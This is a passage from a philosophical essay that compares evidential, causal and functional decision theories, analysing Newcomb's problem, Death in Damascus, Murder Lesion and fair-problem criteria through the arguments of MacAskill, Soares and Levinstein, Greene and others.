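MacAskill describes followers of EDT as favouring smoking, which is probably a slip. On the usual reading, EDT advises against smoking, and he relies on that reading elsewhere in the essay. Some of EDT's defenders, however, deny that it gives this advice. Eells's argument from self-knowledge, known as the "tickle defence," also applies here. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would provide, so EDT lets her smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the defence in a footnote,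 but add that the version of EDT it supports also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. EDT's row would then match CDT's.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates the charge. It argues that FDT's defenders can say their theory gets the most of the utility that depends on an agent's algorithm, but causal theorists can equally say that CDT gets the most utility causally, and evidential theorists that EDT gets the most evidentially. The post then presents FDT's defenders with a dilemma, based on the claim that EDT followers are less likely to smoke and so will be healthier on average in a world with the lesion. If averages decide which theory wins, EDT wins there; otherwise, FDT's defenders can't appeal to averages in Newcomb's problem.

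The dilemma works only if EDT's followers are healthier, which doesn't follow from the correlation between smoking and the lesion. If the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, EDT's followers will get cancer as often as anyone else and will go without the pleasure of smoking. They will be healthier if people without the lesion are more likely to adopt EDT.

### Hoping that a daughter holds FDT

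So far we have mostly compared acts, but we can also compare holding one theory with holding another. Yudkowsky and Soares do this when they claim that parents from all three camps would be delighted to learn that their daughter follows FDT, because its followers are better at getting what they want. They also ask the reader to imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their children, in case the children adopt the "correct" theory and do worse.

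A parent who asks which decision theory it would be best to *hear* that his daughter holds is asking EDT's question about theories instead of acts. (Yudkowsky and Soares summarize EDT as asking which act "would be the best news to hear I took.") If he is deciding whether to hide a textbook that could change her theory, he wants to know what effect the book would have, which is CDT's question.

The answers can differ. Suppose that people with the lesion, who love smoking, tend to reject any theory that forbids it. As a result, 10% of EDT's followers have the lesion, compared with 50% of FDT's. A parent who learns that his daughter holds EDT can expect her to end up with $892,000. If he learns that she holds FDT, he can expect $501,000, including the value of smoking, so EDT is much better news. But giving her a book that converts her from EDT to FDT would gain her $1,000, because it would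 lead her to smoke without giving her the lesion.

MacAskill responds to the daughter argument by saying that the best theory for her to hold depends on what the world is like. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. If he knew that she didn't have the gene, he would hope that she follows CDT, presumably so that she could smoke without worrying. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope that she follows EDT or FDT, but if he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope that she follows CDT. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she follows any other theory.

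His hopes about the gene and the unopened boxes are also responses to news. If a predictor decided decades ago whether to put a million dollars in a box, converting the daughter to FDT today won't change what is in it. Her father can still hope that she turns out to be a one-boxer, because one-boxers usually find the million. Likewise, a causal theorist would be delighted to learn that she herself was about to take one box, yet she doesn't regard that as a reason to take only one. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be right that all three camps would welcome the news about the daughter in a world full of Newcomb problems. A causal theorist can welcome it and still think the daughter should take both boxes when she reaches them.

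MacAskill adds that the best theory for a real person to use would look nothing like EDT, CDT or FDT, because no human brain could do the calculations any of them requires at every moment. He writes that he almost always follows rough rules of thumb and is very glad that he does.

### Global CDT

MacAskill's preferred alternative is global CDT, which applies CDT to everything we might want to evaluate, including acts, rules, dispositions and the sort of person to be. He defines *global expected utility theory* as the view that, for any kind of thing we can evaluate, the right one is the one that maximises expected utility. Global CDT is the version that calculates expected utility as CDT does.

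He illustrates it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to global CDT, defecting is the right act (he assumes the other person would use the money poorly). But the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, for example if she will face many such dilemmas, her record affects who will deal with her, and other people can tell what she is like.

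MacAskill would say something similar about Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and rescues her only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. On MacAskill's view, it is rational for her to become someone who would pay, because that gets her rescued, but irrational to hand over the money in town. Philosophers sometimes call this "rational irrationality," but he thinks the phrase is inaccurate, because neither the disposition to pay nor the act of paying is both rational and irrational.

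Global CDT uses CDT's supposition rule at every level. To score a disposition, we imagine the agent acquiring it and hold fixed whatever acquiring it would not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a CDT agent who is offered two commitments. One works like the one-boxing pill and takes effect before the predictor makes its prediction. The other would bind her not to smoke and would take effect before her cancer spreads. She would eagerly accept the first and reject the second, which does nothing for her health. So if she applies CDT to commitments early enough, it endorses one-boxing and smoking, the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to FDT.

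CDT endorses a disposition to one-box only for forecasts that haven't been made yet. If the predictor made its forecast last week, an agent who binds herself today to take one box gives up $1,000 without changing what is in the other. On LessWrong, people call the theory that a CDT agent would choose to switch to "son of CDT." Someone who follows it takes one box if the predictor studied her after the switch and both boxes if it studied her before. This dependence on a date looks arbitrary to a defender of FDT, but to a causal theorist the date matters because her new disposition can influence only the forecasts made after she adopts it.

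### Success-first decision theory

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends a linking principle of the kind that MacAskill doesn't use. In his view, the rational act is the one that the most successful decision theory for the problem at hand recommends. Differences in ability, false beliefs and bad luck can keep people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to treat a person's rationality as another obstacle. He suggests that if people didn't differ in these other ways, we might think that those who tend to do best are the most rational.

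Greene models his approach on scientific experiments. To test whether a drug cures a disease, a pharmacist varies the drug and controls for other influences. Decision theorists can run a similar thought experiment, but they must choose what to vary. If we vary the agent's act in Newcomb's problem and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. If we instead vary the agent's decision theory, the predictor responds to the difference, and followers of one-boxing theories usually get the $1 million. Greene concludes that, for a causal theorist, the real disagreement about Newcomb's problem is over which experiment to run, and that talk of rival kinds of expected utility is a distraction.

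The same method favours smoking in the lesion problem. Greene assumes that some independent process gives the lesion to a certain share of the population, and that neither a person's choice nor her decision theory affects who gets it. Someone who follows a theory that recommends against smoking therefore gives up a pleasure without gaining any protection.

His measure resembles Sjölander's, since both set an agent's decision theory from outside and hold fixed whatever the theory does not cause. Greene recognises that an evidential theorist could design a different experiment that varies the act but controls only for factors that are evidentially independent of it. The forecast could then vary with the act, and one-boxing would have the higher average return. His reservations are that many people have the intuition that rational choice is about what causes what, and that the design may lead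 to the wrong advice about smoking. Neither reservation is an experimental result. The experimenter has to choose a supposition rule before she knows what to control for, and she can't infer the right choice from the outcome.

Greene's experiment begins when an agent can adopt a decision theory, which sets it apart from global CDT and FDT. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, her theory cannot have influenced the forecast. Greene writes that we might learn from an experiment on such a case about the process that generates agents, but not about how rationally the agents decide. An FDT agent takes one box even then, if the forecast depended on her algorithm.

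The table below compares the measures for a predictor that models an agent's reasoning with 90% accuracy. The agent is an adult who doesn't know what the opaque box contains.

| Time of the forecast | Global CDT, for a disposition she acquires today | Greene | EDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | One box | One box | One box |
| Last week | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Before her birth | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

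Greene doesn't explicitly say what an agent should do if the forecast was made before her birth, but his treatment of the lesion implies that she should take both boxes.

MacAskill traces the success-first idea to several earlier philosophers, and his objections to them show how much still depends on the supposition rule. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to a plan she has actually resolved to follow. If she first hears of the predictor after it has made its forecast, she has made no resolution, so she takes both boxes. Christopher Meacham avoids this by asking which overall strategy the agent would have chosen for herself based on her initial credences, the degrees of confidence she would have before acquiring any evidence.

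Greene reports that Meacham's formula has a colon where those of EDT and CDT have "given" and "given do", and that Meacham leaves open whether to read it evidentially or causally. His theory advises against smoking if read evidentially, while the causal reading permits smoking but may no longer recommend one-boxing. This is because an agent with no evidence doesn't know whether the predictor has already made its forecast. If the predictor is nearly perfect and she thinks the chance that it hasn't is below 0.001, two-boxing is the better strategy. Greene wants a theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking, and he suggests that FDT might do so by using logical counterfactuals in place of causation and time.

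Some of MacAskill's points about the daughter have less force against Greene's approach. Greene compares theories for idealised agents with accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation, so it doesn't matter that no human brain could run them. He also excludes problems that reward or punish people for holding a particular theory, such as one where followers of FDT are burned at the stake. He argues that counting those problems would be like calling a flu treatment ineffective because somebody had poisoned the patients who received it. But he accepts that a theory's success depends on the problem, and he suspects that no theory does best in every problem he allows. This position is more modest than the claim that FDT gets the most utility.

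Even so, a causal theorist can accept every result of Greene's experiments and reject the principle that connects them to acts. Greene acknowledges this, writing that people who think rationality depends on the effects of acts "should just accept that rational agents end up worse off" in Newcomb's problem. Most philosophers who write about the problem seem to agree with the causal theorist that rationality applies first to choices. *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the volume that contains Greene's chapter, reports that most of the volume's contributors hold this view, and lists Greene among the few who explore the view that rationality applies first to dispositions.

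### Commitment theory

The July 2026 LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* discusses MacAskill's remark that FDT is playing a different game. It proposes that FDT's defenders present their work as a study of commitments and leave the question of which choices are rational to decision theory. According to the post, everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself in advance not to pay a blackmailer who can predict you, you should. The post therefore recommends a "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing.

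Someone who has made this commitment refuses to pay the blackmailer and pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. According to the post, she acts just as an FDT agent would, but she needn't claim that her acts are rational. On this account, commitment theory describes how "we should force our future selves to be irrational."

The author thinks this improves on global CDT, partly because it is a single principle, whereas global CDT evaluates acts, rules and dispositions separately. It also covers situations nobody foresaw. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for money if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have paid you a much larger sum, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Suppose the "coin" is a mathematical fact, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even, so heads was never possible. If you hear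 of the game only after learning the result, global CDT gives you no reason to become someone who pays. A commitment theorist pays because it would have been good to commit to paying before she knew the result.

Wei Dai, whose earlier work on LessWrong was a forerunner of FDT, objected in a comment that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too soon. Dai doesn't want to concede that we should ever make ourselves irrational until we have ruled out the possibility of a theory on which we should always do what is rational. The post's author agrees that the framing fails in the end, because nobody can fully justify FDT's advice without making metaphysical claims, but recommends it as a way to start the conversation.

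The author calls the great commitment tautologically good, but whether a particular commitment *would have been* good depends on which supposition rule we use. A commitment not to smoke would not have affected the lesion under CDT's rule, but it would have been good under EDT's rule if people without the lesion are more likely to make it. The author grants that commitment theory needs the correct counterfactuals and treats them as a separate issue, the one that divides EDT from CDT.

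A CDT agent also would not agree to the whole of the great commitment. She has reason today to bind herself with respect to predictions made in the future, but not those already made. The author answers that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. That is plausible for everyday life, but in the standard version of Newcomb's problem somebody has already made such a prediction.

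## How Soares and Levinstein answer the charge

Soares had accepted part of this charge long before MacAskill wrote his essay. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that maximizing expected utility doesn't settle which action is best unless we also have a method for working out what would follow from each action. Their example is a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, the agent's best action under CDT is to turn itself into a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. After the copying, its preferences are the same, but its best action under CDT is to defect because its choice no longer affects the copy.

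Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* also came before MacAskill's essay. MIRI announced the paper in March 2017, and Soares and Levinstein presented it at a workshop that May, more than two years before the essay appeared. *The Journal of Philosophy* published it in May 2020. An anonymised preprint never mentions MacAskill. The abstract became slightly more cautious, changing from "fatal counterexamples" to EDT and CDT in the workshop version to "counterexamples" in the published one.

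We therefore have to piece together an answer from what Soares and Levinstein wrote for other purposes. The most direct statement is in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an April 2017 exchange in which Soares responds to an unnamed reader of the paper. Levinstein may not share Soares's views there, since he does not accept FDT, according to a correction to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

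### Which impossibilities to imagine

Much of the exchange concerns Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She will die if she and Death are in the same city, and she values survival at $1,000. Death, a perfect predictor, chose his city yesterday.

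A CDT agent can't settle on a plan. If she is sure she will stay, she is also sure that Death will be in Damascus, so fleeing looks $999 better. If she is sure she will flee, staying looks better. James Joyce's version of CDT has her adjust her confidence until the two options look equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% confident of staying. Joyce then permits either choice. If she chooses at random with those odds, she will die every time, and nearly half the time she will also have paid for the journey.

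The reader complains that the problem violates the usual assumptions about rational agents, because a CDT agent who correctly predicts where she will go can't make the best response to that belief. Soares replies that the reader is using CDT's notion of a best response. The best response on FDT's notion is to stay, since Death will be wherever her algorithm sends her and staying saves $1. To define a best response, we have to say what would follow from each option, and "how to set up those counterfactuals is the very point under contention."

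Soares thus grants the premise behind the charge of circularity, but he denies that this leaves the theories on an equal footing. Since every deterministic agent has to imagine choices it cannot make, he thinks we should ask "which impossibilities are the right ones to imagine." A CDT agent imagines escaping a Death she knows to be infallible, which Soares considers the wrong kind of impossibility.

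*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* quotes Wolfgang Schwarz, who rejects the comparison. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine her decision function outputting one-boxing, not her hands doing something other than what the function outputs. This is a good reply where the predictor is fallible, because a world in which he mispredicts her choice is unlikely but possible. Where the predictor is perfect, CDT does have her imagine him making a mistake. A causal theorist can still say that "perfect" describes only the predictions Death actually makes. Similarly, every coin in my pocket may be a dime, but a penny put there would not become one. When supposing a different choice, Soares would hold Death's accuracy fixed, while the causal theorist would hold Death's location fixed.

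Soares also describes success in a way that seems to avoid the issue. He thinks the point of running a decision theory is to make bad outcomes inconsistent with the agent's running it. Suppose an agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she normally would, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital visit. We tell her that she takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her. An EDT agent concludes that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and what we told her is true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 and proves us wrong.

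We can check which agent wins by working out what each one does, without asking what would have happened if she had acted differently. To compare theories, however, we have to put different agents into the same problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, points out that this is easy from the outside, where we have defined the problem as a function of the agent and can plug in a different one. But it also asks whether we are fooling ourselves by setting up problems this way, and whether there are any correct counterfactuals at all. For instance, when we replace a two-boxer with a one-boxer, we have to decide whether the predictor examines the one-boxer before filling the box.

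### The argument from clear cases

*Cheating Death in Damascus* relies on a different argument. Soares and Levinstein write that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided for it to decide between the theories. They use problems whose answers they think are clear to choose a theory, and then accept that theory's advice about Newcomb's problem. If FDT became the consensus theory, one-boxing should become the consensus choice.

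One of their clear cases is Random Coin, which they take from Arif Ahmed. It is like Death in Damascus, except that travel is free and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she buys it and uses it to choose her city, she has a 50% chance of survival, whereas she will certainly die if she doesn't.

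A CDT agent doesn't buy the coin. If *p* is her probability that Death is in Damascus, she values staying at (1 − *p*) × $1,000 and fleeing at *p* × $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more to her. Letting the coin decide is worth $499 after the $1 price, whatever *p* is.

| | Value according to CDT | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the coin | 499 | 499 |
| Choose a city without it | At least 500 for the better city | 0 |

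Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would turn down the coin. They concede in a footnote that the case counts only against certain versions of CDT, including Joyce's, and that some other version might recommend buying.

Death on Olympus is meant to catch every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she avoids Death she will live forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she will get to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501. Her net payoffs are as follows:

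| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing has a lower payoff than either of the other options wherever Death is, so CDT rules it out, and the agent dies in one of the cities with a payoff of 0. But Death is always where the agent is, so only the payoffs on the diagonal occur. EDT and FDT agents climb and get 500.

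This argument avoids the circle described earlier because a person can judge that the agent should buy the coin or climb the mountain before having any theory of what depends on what. If enough people share such judgments, the judgments can count as evidence for a theory that agrees with them, even without a neutral ranking of the theories.

Death on Olympus has much in common with Newcomb's problem, though. If Newcomb's predictor is perfect, the only payoffs that occur are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and the act that goes with the larger payoff is again dominated. A causal theorist who isn't moved by the million can respond to the 500 in the same way, by saying that with Death waiting on the mountain, a climber could have gone anywhere else and lived forever. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek describes himself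 as a causal theorist who disagrees that Death in Damascus and the other standard cases call for a new theory, and he grants the intuitive verdicts only for the sake of discussion. The verdicts in these cases may be clearer than in Newcomb's problem, but they are still disputed.

Soares and Levinstein also need a case against EDT, which gives the advice they want in both Random Coin and Death on Olympus. They use the blackmail letter about termites and recommend refusing to pay, even though recipients who pay lose far less than those who refuse. Their verdict in Death on Olympus agrees with how travellers actually fare, but their verdict on the letter goes against how recipients fare. It relies on a claim about what paying would change, and evidential theorists dispute that claim's relevance.

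Soares acknowledges the limits of this kind of argument. In MIRI's exchange, he cites a blackmail case from his work with Fallenstein. A researcher who has copied an AI system's original source code can release a virus that would cost the system and himself at least $150 million each, unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After the code is copied, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. A CDT system doesn't do this, because rewriting itself won't change the copy the researcher is studying, and so it ends up paying.

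Soares says that this argument against CDT must start from a "pre-theoretic vantage point." CDT is internally consistent, and he thinks no argument could persuade a true CDT agent to abandon it for problems that began in the agent's past. The example can persuade people because they are not true CDT agents. They may adopt CDT for its virtues and give it up when they find that it recommends something they consider plainly bad. This is a reasonable way to choose a theory, but it limits what the claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals can establish. The score of 500 against 0 helps explain why someone might want to climb Olympus, but it gives no independent reason to climb to a person who has looked at the same table and thinks climbing is a mistake.

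### Fair problems

Causal theorists such as David Lewis have replied to similar scores by saying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems do. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory," which tells people to choose whichever option comes first alphabetically. A predictor could make people who follow this theory rich and punish everyone else, but that wouldn't make it a good theory.

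Soares and Levinstein argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she doesn't care how people reach their decisions. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever theory they hold. Soares and Levinstein therefore restrict their claim to fair problems, where payoffs depend on what agents do and not on the theories they follow. Soares adds that if we can't blame CDT for the choices it recommends here, we can hardly blame any agent for a bad choice, since she could always say she was at the mercy of her decision theory.

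The idea of a fair problem is attractive, and we can define it without counterfactuals. We could call a problem fair if people who make the same choice earn the same on average, whichever theory they hold. To apply this test, we only need to sort people by choice and theory and compare their average earnings.

But FDT can't beat EDT under this definition when agents make a single choice and observe nothing relevant beforehand. In such a problem, a theory's followers earn whatever people who choose its recommended option earn. An EDT agent with accurate beliefs chooses the option for which those earnings are highest. Followers of any other theory can at most match her earnings, as FDT's followers do in Newcomb's problem and Death on Olympus.

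FDT agents sometimes do worse than EDT agents. When the predictor bases its prediction on eye colour and the players don't know their own, FDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. If one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, whatever theory they hold, the FDT agents get $799,000 less on average.

A defender of FDT will say that this problem is unfair because the contents of the box depend on the player's eyes, not her behaviour. The objection is sensible, but it requires "depend" to mean more than correlation, and the rival theories disagree about what more it means.

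| What it takes for earnings to depend only on behaviour | Predictor models the player's reasoning | Predictor goes by eye colour |
|---|---|---|
| Players who choose alike earn alike on average | Fair | Fair |
| The player's choice causes whatever makes one player richer than another | Unfair | Unfair |
| Earnings vary only with the output of the player's algorithm | Fair | Unfair |

Only the last definition includes the version of Newcomb's problem in which FDT does well and excludes the one in which it does badly. It relies on FDT's supposition rule to do this, so doing best in problems that are fair in this sense is not a neutral measure of FDT's success.

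FDT can still beat EDT in problems where the agent sees something before she chooses, such as the termite letter. But in those problems we also have to decide whether to score her before or after she sees it.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention another difficulty in a footnote. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. The punishment depends only on what people do, so the problem seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, yet Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair to the FDT agent. They would prefer to compare her result with how a CDT agent does when she has to act differently from a copy of a CDT agent, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in a principled and general way.

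The same difficulty arises in a case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT advised against having children, he might well not exist. Since he would rather be miserable than not exist, FDT advises him to have children. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* argues that CDT followers in this situation stay childless and do better. Heighn, who defends FDT, answers that following CDT "wasn't an option" and that the case is unfair to FDT. A defender of FDT might want to assume that the CDT follower's father also followed CDT, in which case many such followers would never have been born. Which comparison is right depends on whether the father's theory should change along with the son's.

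The June 2026 dispute over FDT reached the same point. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes a predictor who gives a million dollars to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so that two-boxers end up richer. The post anticipates that FDT's defenders will call this unfair and replies that Newcomb's problem is unfair "in precisely this way."

That claim is too strong. The new predictor rewards people for what they would do in another problem, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards them for what it forecasts they will do in this one. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes the new predictor's problem but allows Newcomb's. But a causal theorist sees an important similarity, because in both problems the reward is fixed before the agent acts, so she can't affect it.

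### Murder Lesion

Soares and Levinstein's treatment of Murder Lesion, a problem from Joyce, shows how much depends on what we count as within a theory's control. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. If she hits him, life in her country will improve (worth 10). If she misses, he will make life much worse (worth −30). Not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion that affects 20% of the population gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

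So in a population of 1,000, 160 people shoot and miss, and 80 shoot and hit. The shooters average (160 × (−30) + 80 × 10) / 240, or about −16.7. If we instead suppose that an agent shoots but keep her chance of having the lesion at 20%, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

An EDT agent doesn't shoot. A CDT agent at first favours shooting, but as she grows more confident that she will shoot, she also grows more confident that she has the lesion. On Joyce's account, this stops when her probability of having the lesion reaches 25%, because shooting and not shooting are then both worth 0.

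*Cheating Death in Damascus* criticises this result using a version in which nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who doesn't shoot lacks it. The CDT agent still shoots about a quarter of the time and averages about −7.5. Soares and Levinstein find it irrational that CDT agents "do predictably worse than agents who never shoot."

Soares and Levinstein say the problem needs more detail before FDT can be applied to it. FDT is a fixed mathematical function, so a lesion cannot change what FDT recommends to an agent with given beliefs and preferences. If people with the lesion shoot more often, the lesion must influence them in some other way. Soares and Levinstein suppose that everyone is born with one of two procedures. One sometimes makes people shoot automatically, and the other sometimes makes them abstain automatically. Otherwise, both procedures follow FDT's recommendation.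 The lesion makes people more likely to have the shooting procedure.

Let *y* be the share of people who act automatically. FDT's advice affects only the remaining 1 − *y*, of whom 20% have the lesion, so recommending shooting raises the population's average result by (1 − *y*) × 2. FDT therefore recommends shooting.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of people act automatically, and that the shooting procedure belongs to eight-ninths of those with the lesion and one-ninth of those without it. These values reproduce Joyce's figures if FDT recommends not shooting. The totals for 1,000 people are as follows:

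| FDT recommends | Shoot and miss | Shoot and hit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shooting | 160 | 80 | −4,000 |
| Shooting | 180 | 160 | −3,800 |

When FDT recommends shooting, the population does better by 200, even though the shooters average about −11.2 and everyone else gets 0. Soares and Levinstein accept that shooters may do worse on average but attribute this to "factors outside of fdt's control." That is correct for this version of the problem, because most of the misses come from people who would have shot whatever FDT recommended.

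But a causal theorist can say the same about CDT. Its formula is also a fixed function of the agent's beliefs and preferences, so a lesion can't change its advice either. If we replace "FDT" with "CDT" throughout Soares and Levinstein's version, the people who act on CDT's advice have the lesion 20% of the time, and shooting is worth 2 for them as well. Soares and Levinstein suggest that a causal theorist might accept the original description as complete, since she thinks she can intervene directly on her act. Even so, they judge CDT by its followers' average in one version of the problem and excuse a poor average among shooters in another.

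That is inconsistent if the two results are meant as a single comparison. FDT gains no advantage when we treat the theories alike. In the detailed version, both CDT and FDT can recommend shooting, and Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that FDT would give the same answer as CDT if the lesion could influence FDT's output the way it influences the act in the original diagram.

The detailed version also departs from Joyce's figures once FDT recommends shooting. In the example, 90% of people with the lesion and 20% of the others shoot, compared with Joyce's 80% and 10%. No other values would restore his figures, because the two percentages always add up to at least 100 when FDT recommends shooting, and his add up to 90. A footnote in MIRI's exchange mentions natural readings of Murder Lesion on which the problem's description is consistent under CDT but contradictory under FDT, but Soares and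 Levinstein chose not to discuss them in the paper.

Soares and Levinstein could adopt a consistent principle, for example that a poor average counts against a theory only if different advice from that theory would have raised the average. In the detailed version, the shooters' poor averages would then count against neither FDT nor CDT. But a causal theorist could use the same principle to excuse two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. She would say that CDT's advice did not empty their boxes and that one-boxers had better opportunities. A defender of FDT would answer that different output from the two-boxers' algorithm would have filled the boxes. We therefore need a supposition rule before we can use the principle to decide which averages count.

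### The missing theory of logical counterfactuals

FDT's own supposition rule still lacks a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms. Soares and Levinstein argue that this doesn't matter for the cases in their paper, because two instances of the same function always give the same output.

That settles what happens with exact copies, but not with predictors whose reasoning only resembles the agent's. It can also be unclear whether something depends on the agent's algorithm at all. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she doesn't want to die, and she is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Soares and Levinstein suggest that psychopathy is a disposition to make certain choices, so she would be a psychopath if her algorithm output "press". FDT then recommends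 not pressing. They note that we could also treat psychopathy as a condition that bypasses her reasoning, like the lesion in Murder Lesion, in which case FDT might recommend pressing.

Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts at a general method for updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. One uses a diagram of logical as well as causal connections. To draw it, we would have to recognise the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs, even in another programming language, and work out how it affects algorithms that only partly resemble it.

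The other attempt searches for mathematical proofs. Suppose High is worth 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, and a very simple program always outputs Low. To find the program's best option, the method starts with the highest payoff and looks for a proof that some option would lead to it. The method can prove that the program does not output Medium. In standard logic, anything follows from an assumption that we can prove false, so the method can also prove that *if* the program outputs Medium, the program gets 3. The method may then identify Medium as the best option, although High is worth more.

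Because of this, if we scored the program by how far it fell short of its best option, we would compare it with the wrong option. Soares and Fallenstein report that the method doesn't make this mistake when it evaluates itself, but it can still misjudge other programs. They aren't sure it is meaningful to ask what would follow if an algorithm violated the laws of logic.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* concludes that there is no fact about what a similar but different algorithm would output if yours did something logically impossible. If so, FDT gives no advice in almost all cases, and a theory that gives no advice can't earn the most utility.

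Kocurek is more optimistic, although he rejects FDT. He points out that "my decision algorithm" can mean either the particular algorithm an agent has or whichever algorithm she might have had. Similarly, someone who says "if the winning number had been even" after 7 wins a lottery is imagining that another number won, not that 7 is even. An agent can likewise suppose that her decision algorithm, whichever it might have been, recommended one-boxing. She is then imagining that she had a different algorithm, which is possible. Kocurek holds that this is arguably enough for FDT's usual verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

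This reading suits human beings, who rarely know what algorithm they use. An artificial agent with access to its source code might know its algorithm, and might have to ask what would happen if that algorithm gave a different output. For such cases, Kocurek suggests reinterpreting the words. To suppose that 7 is even, we consider ways of using "7" and "even" that would make the sentence "7 is even" true, then ask what else would be true under them. He accepts that this isn't a complete theory, because which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context.

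He also suggests that artificial agents could learn which ways of handling these counterfactuals bring the most utility in typical situations. That might produce useful agents, but someone would first have to decide how to measure their success. If we chose FDT's counterfactuals because they scored well by some measure, we could not use those counterfactuals to justify the measure.

For now, the claim that FDT does best in all fair problems is hard to test. We can check the calculations in Death on Olympus because the case specifies how Death's location is related to the agent's choice. For an arbitrary problem, we have no general procedure for working out what FDT recommends or whether the problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer a "general-purpose metric for comparing theories" to their informal survey of well-known cases.

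A complete theory of logical counterfactuals would give Soares and Levinstein part of what they want. It might establish, for example, that if a two-boxer's algorithm had recommended one box, the million would have been in the box. But a causal theorist could accept this, just as she accepts the value of the one-boxing pill, and still deny that it gives anyone a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

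## Comparing what agents actually earn on average

Someone who has given up on logical counterfactuals might instead compare what one-boxers and two-boxers actually earn on average. This comparison doesn't require any claim about what anyone *would* have earned.

One-boxers are richer on average, and this isn't luck, since the gap remains however many people play. But the record of earnings doesn't show whether they are richer because of what they chose, or because whatever led them to choose it had already led the predictor to fill their boxes.

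### What an average measures

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare the data an agent would need to apply each theory. To apply EDT, an agent can observe similar agents facing the same problem and record what they saw, did and received. To apply CDT, the agent needs an experiment that assigns choices from outside, at random, and in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. A table of average earnings is therefore the kind of data that EDT uses.

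To find the average earnings of people who did *a*, we multiply the share of them who were in each state by what *a* pays in that state, and add up the results. If an agent's beliefs match the record, each share equals her P(*s* given *a*), and the sum is the expected utility that EDT assigns to *a*. For her, choosing the act with the highest average return is therefore the same as following EDT.

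Causal theorists also use averages when each state is equally common among people who choose differently. Arntzenius (2007) shows in *No Regrets* that in such cases an agent who follows CDT, and whose beliefs match the actual frequencies, also maximises her average return. In his example, Harry bets on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1.

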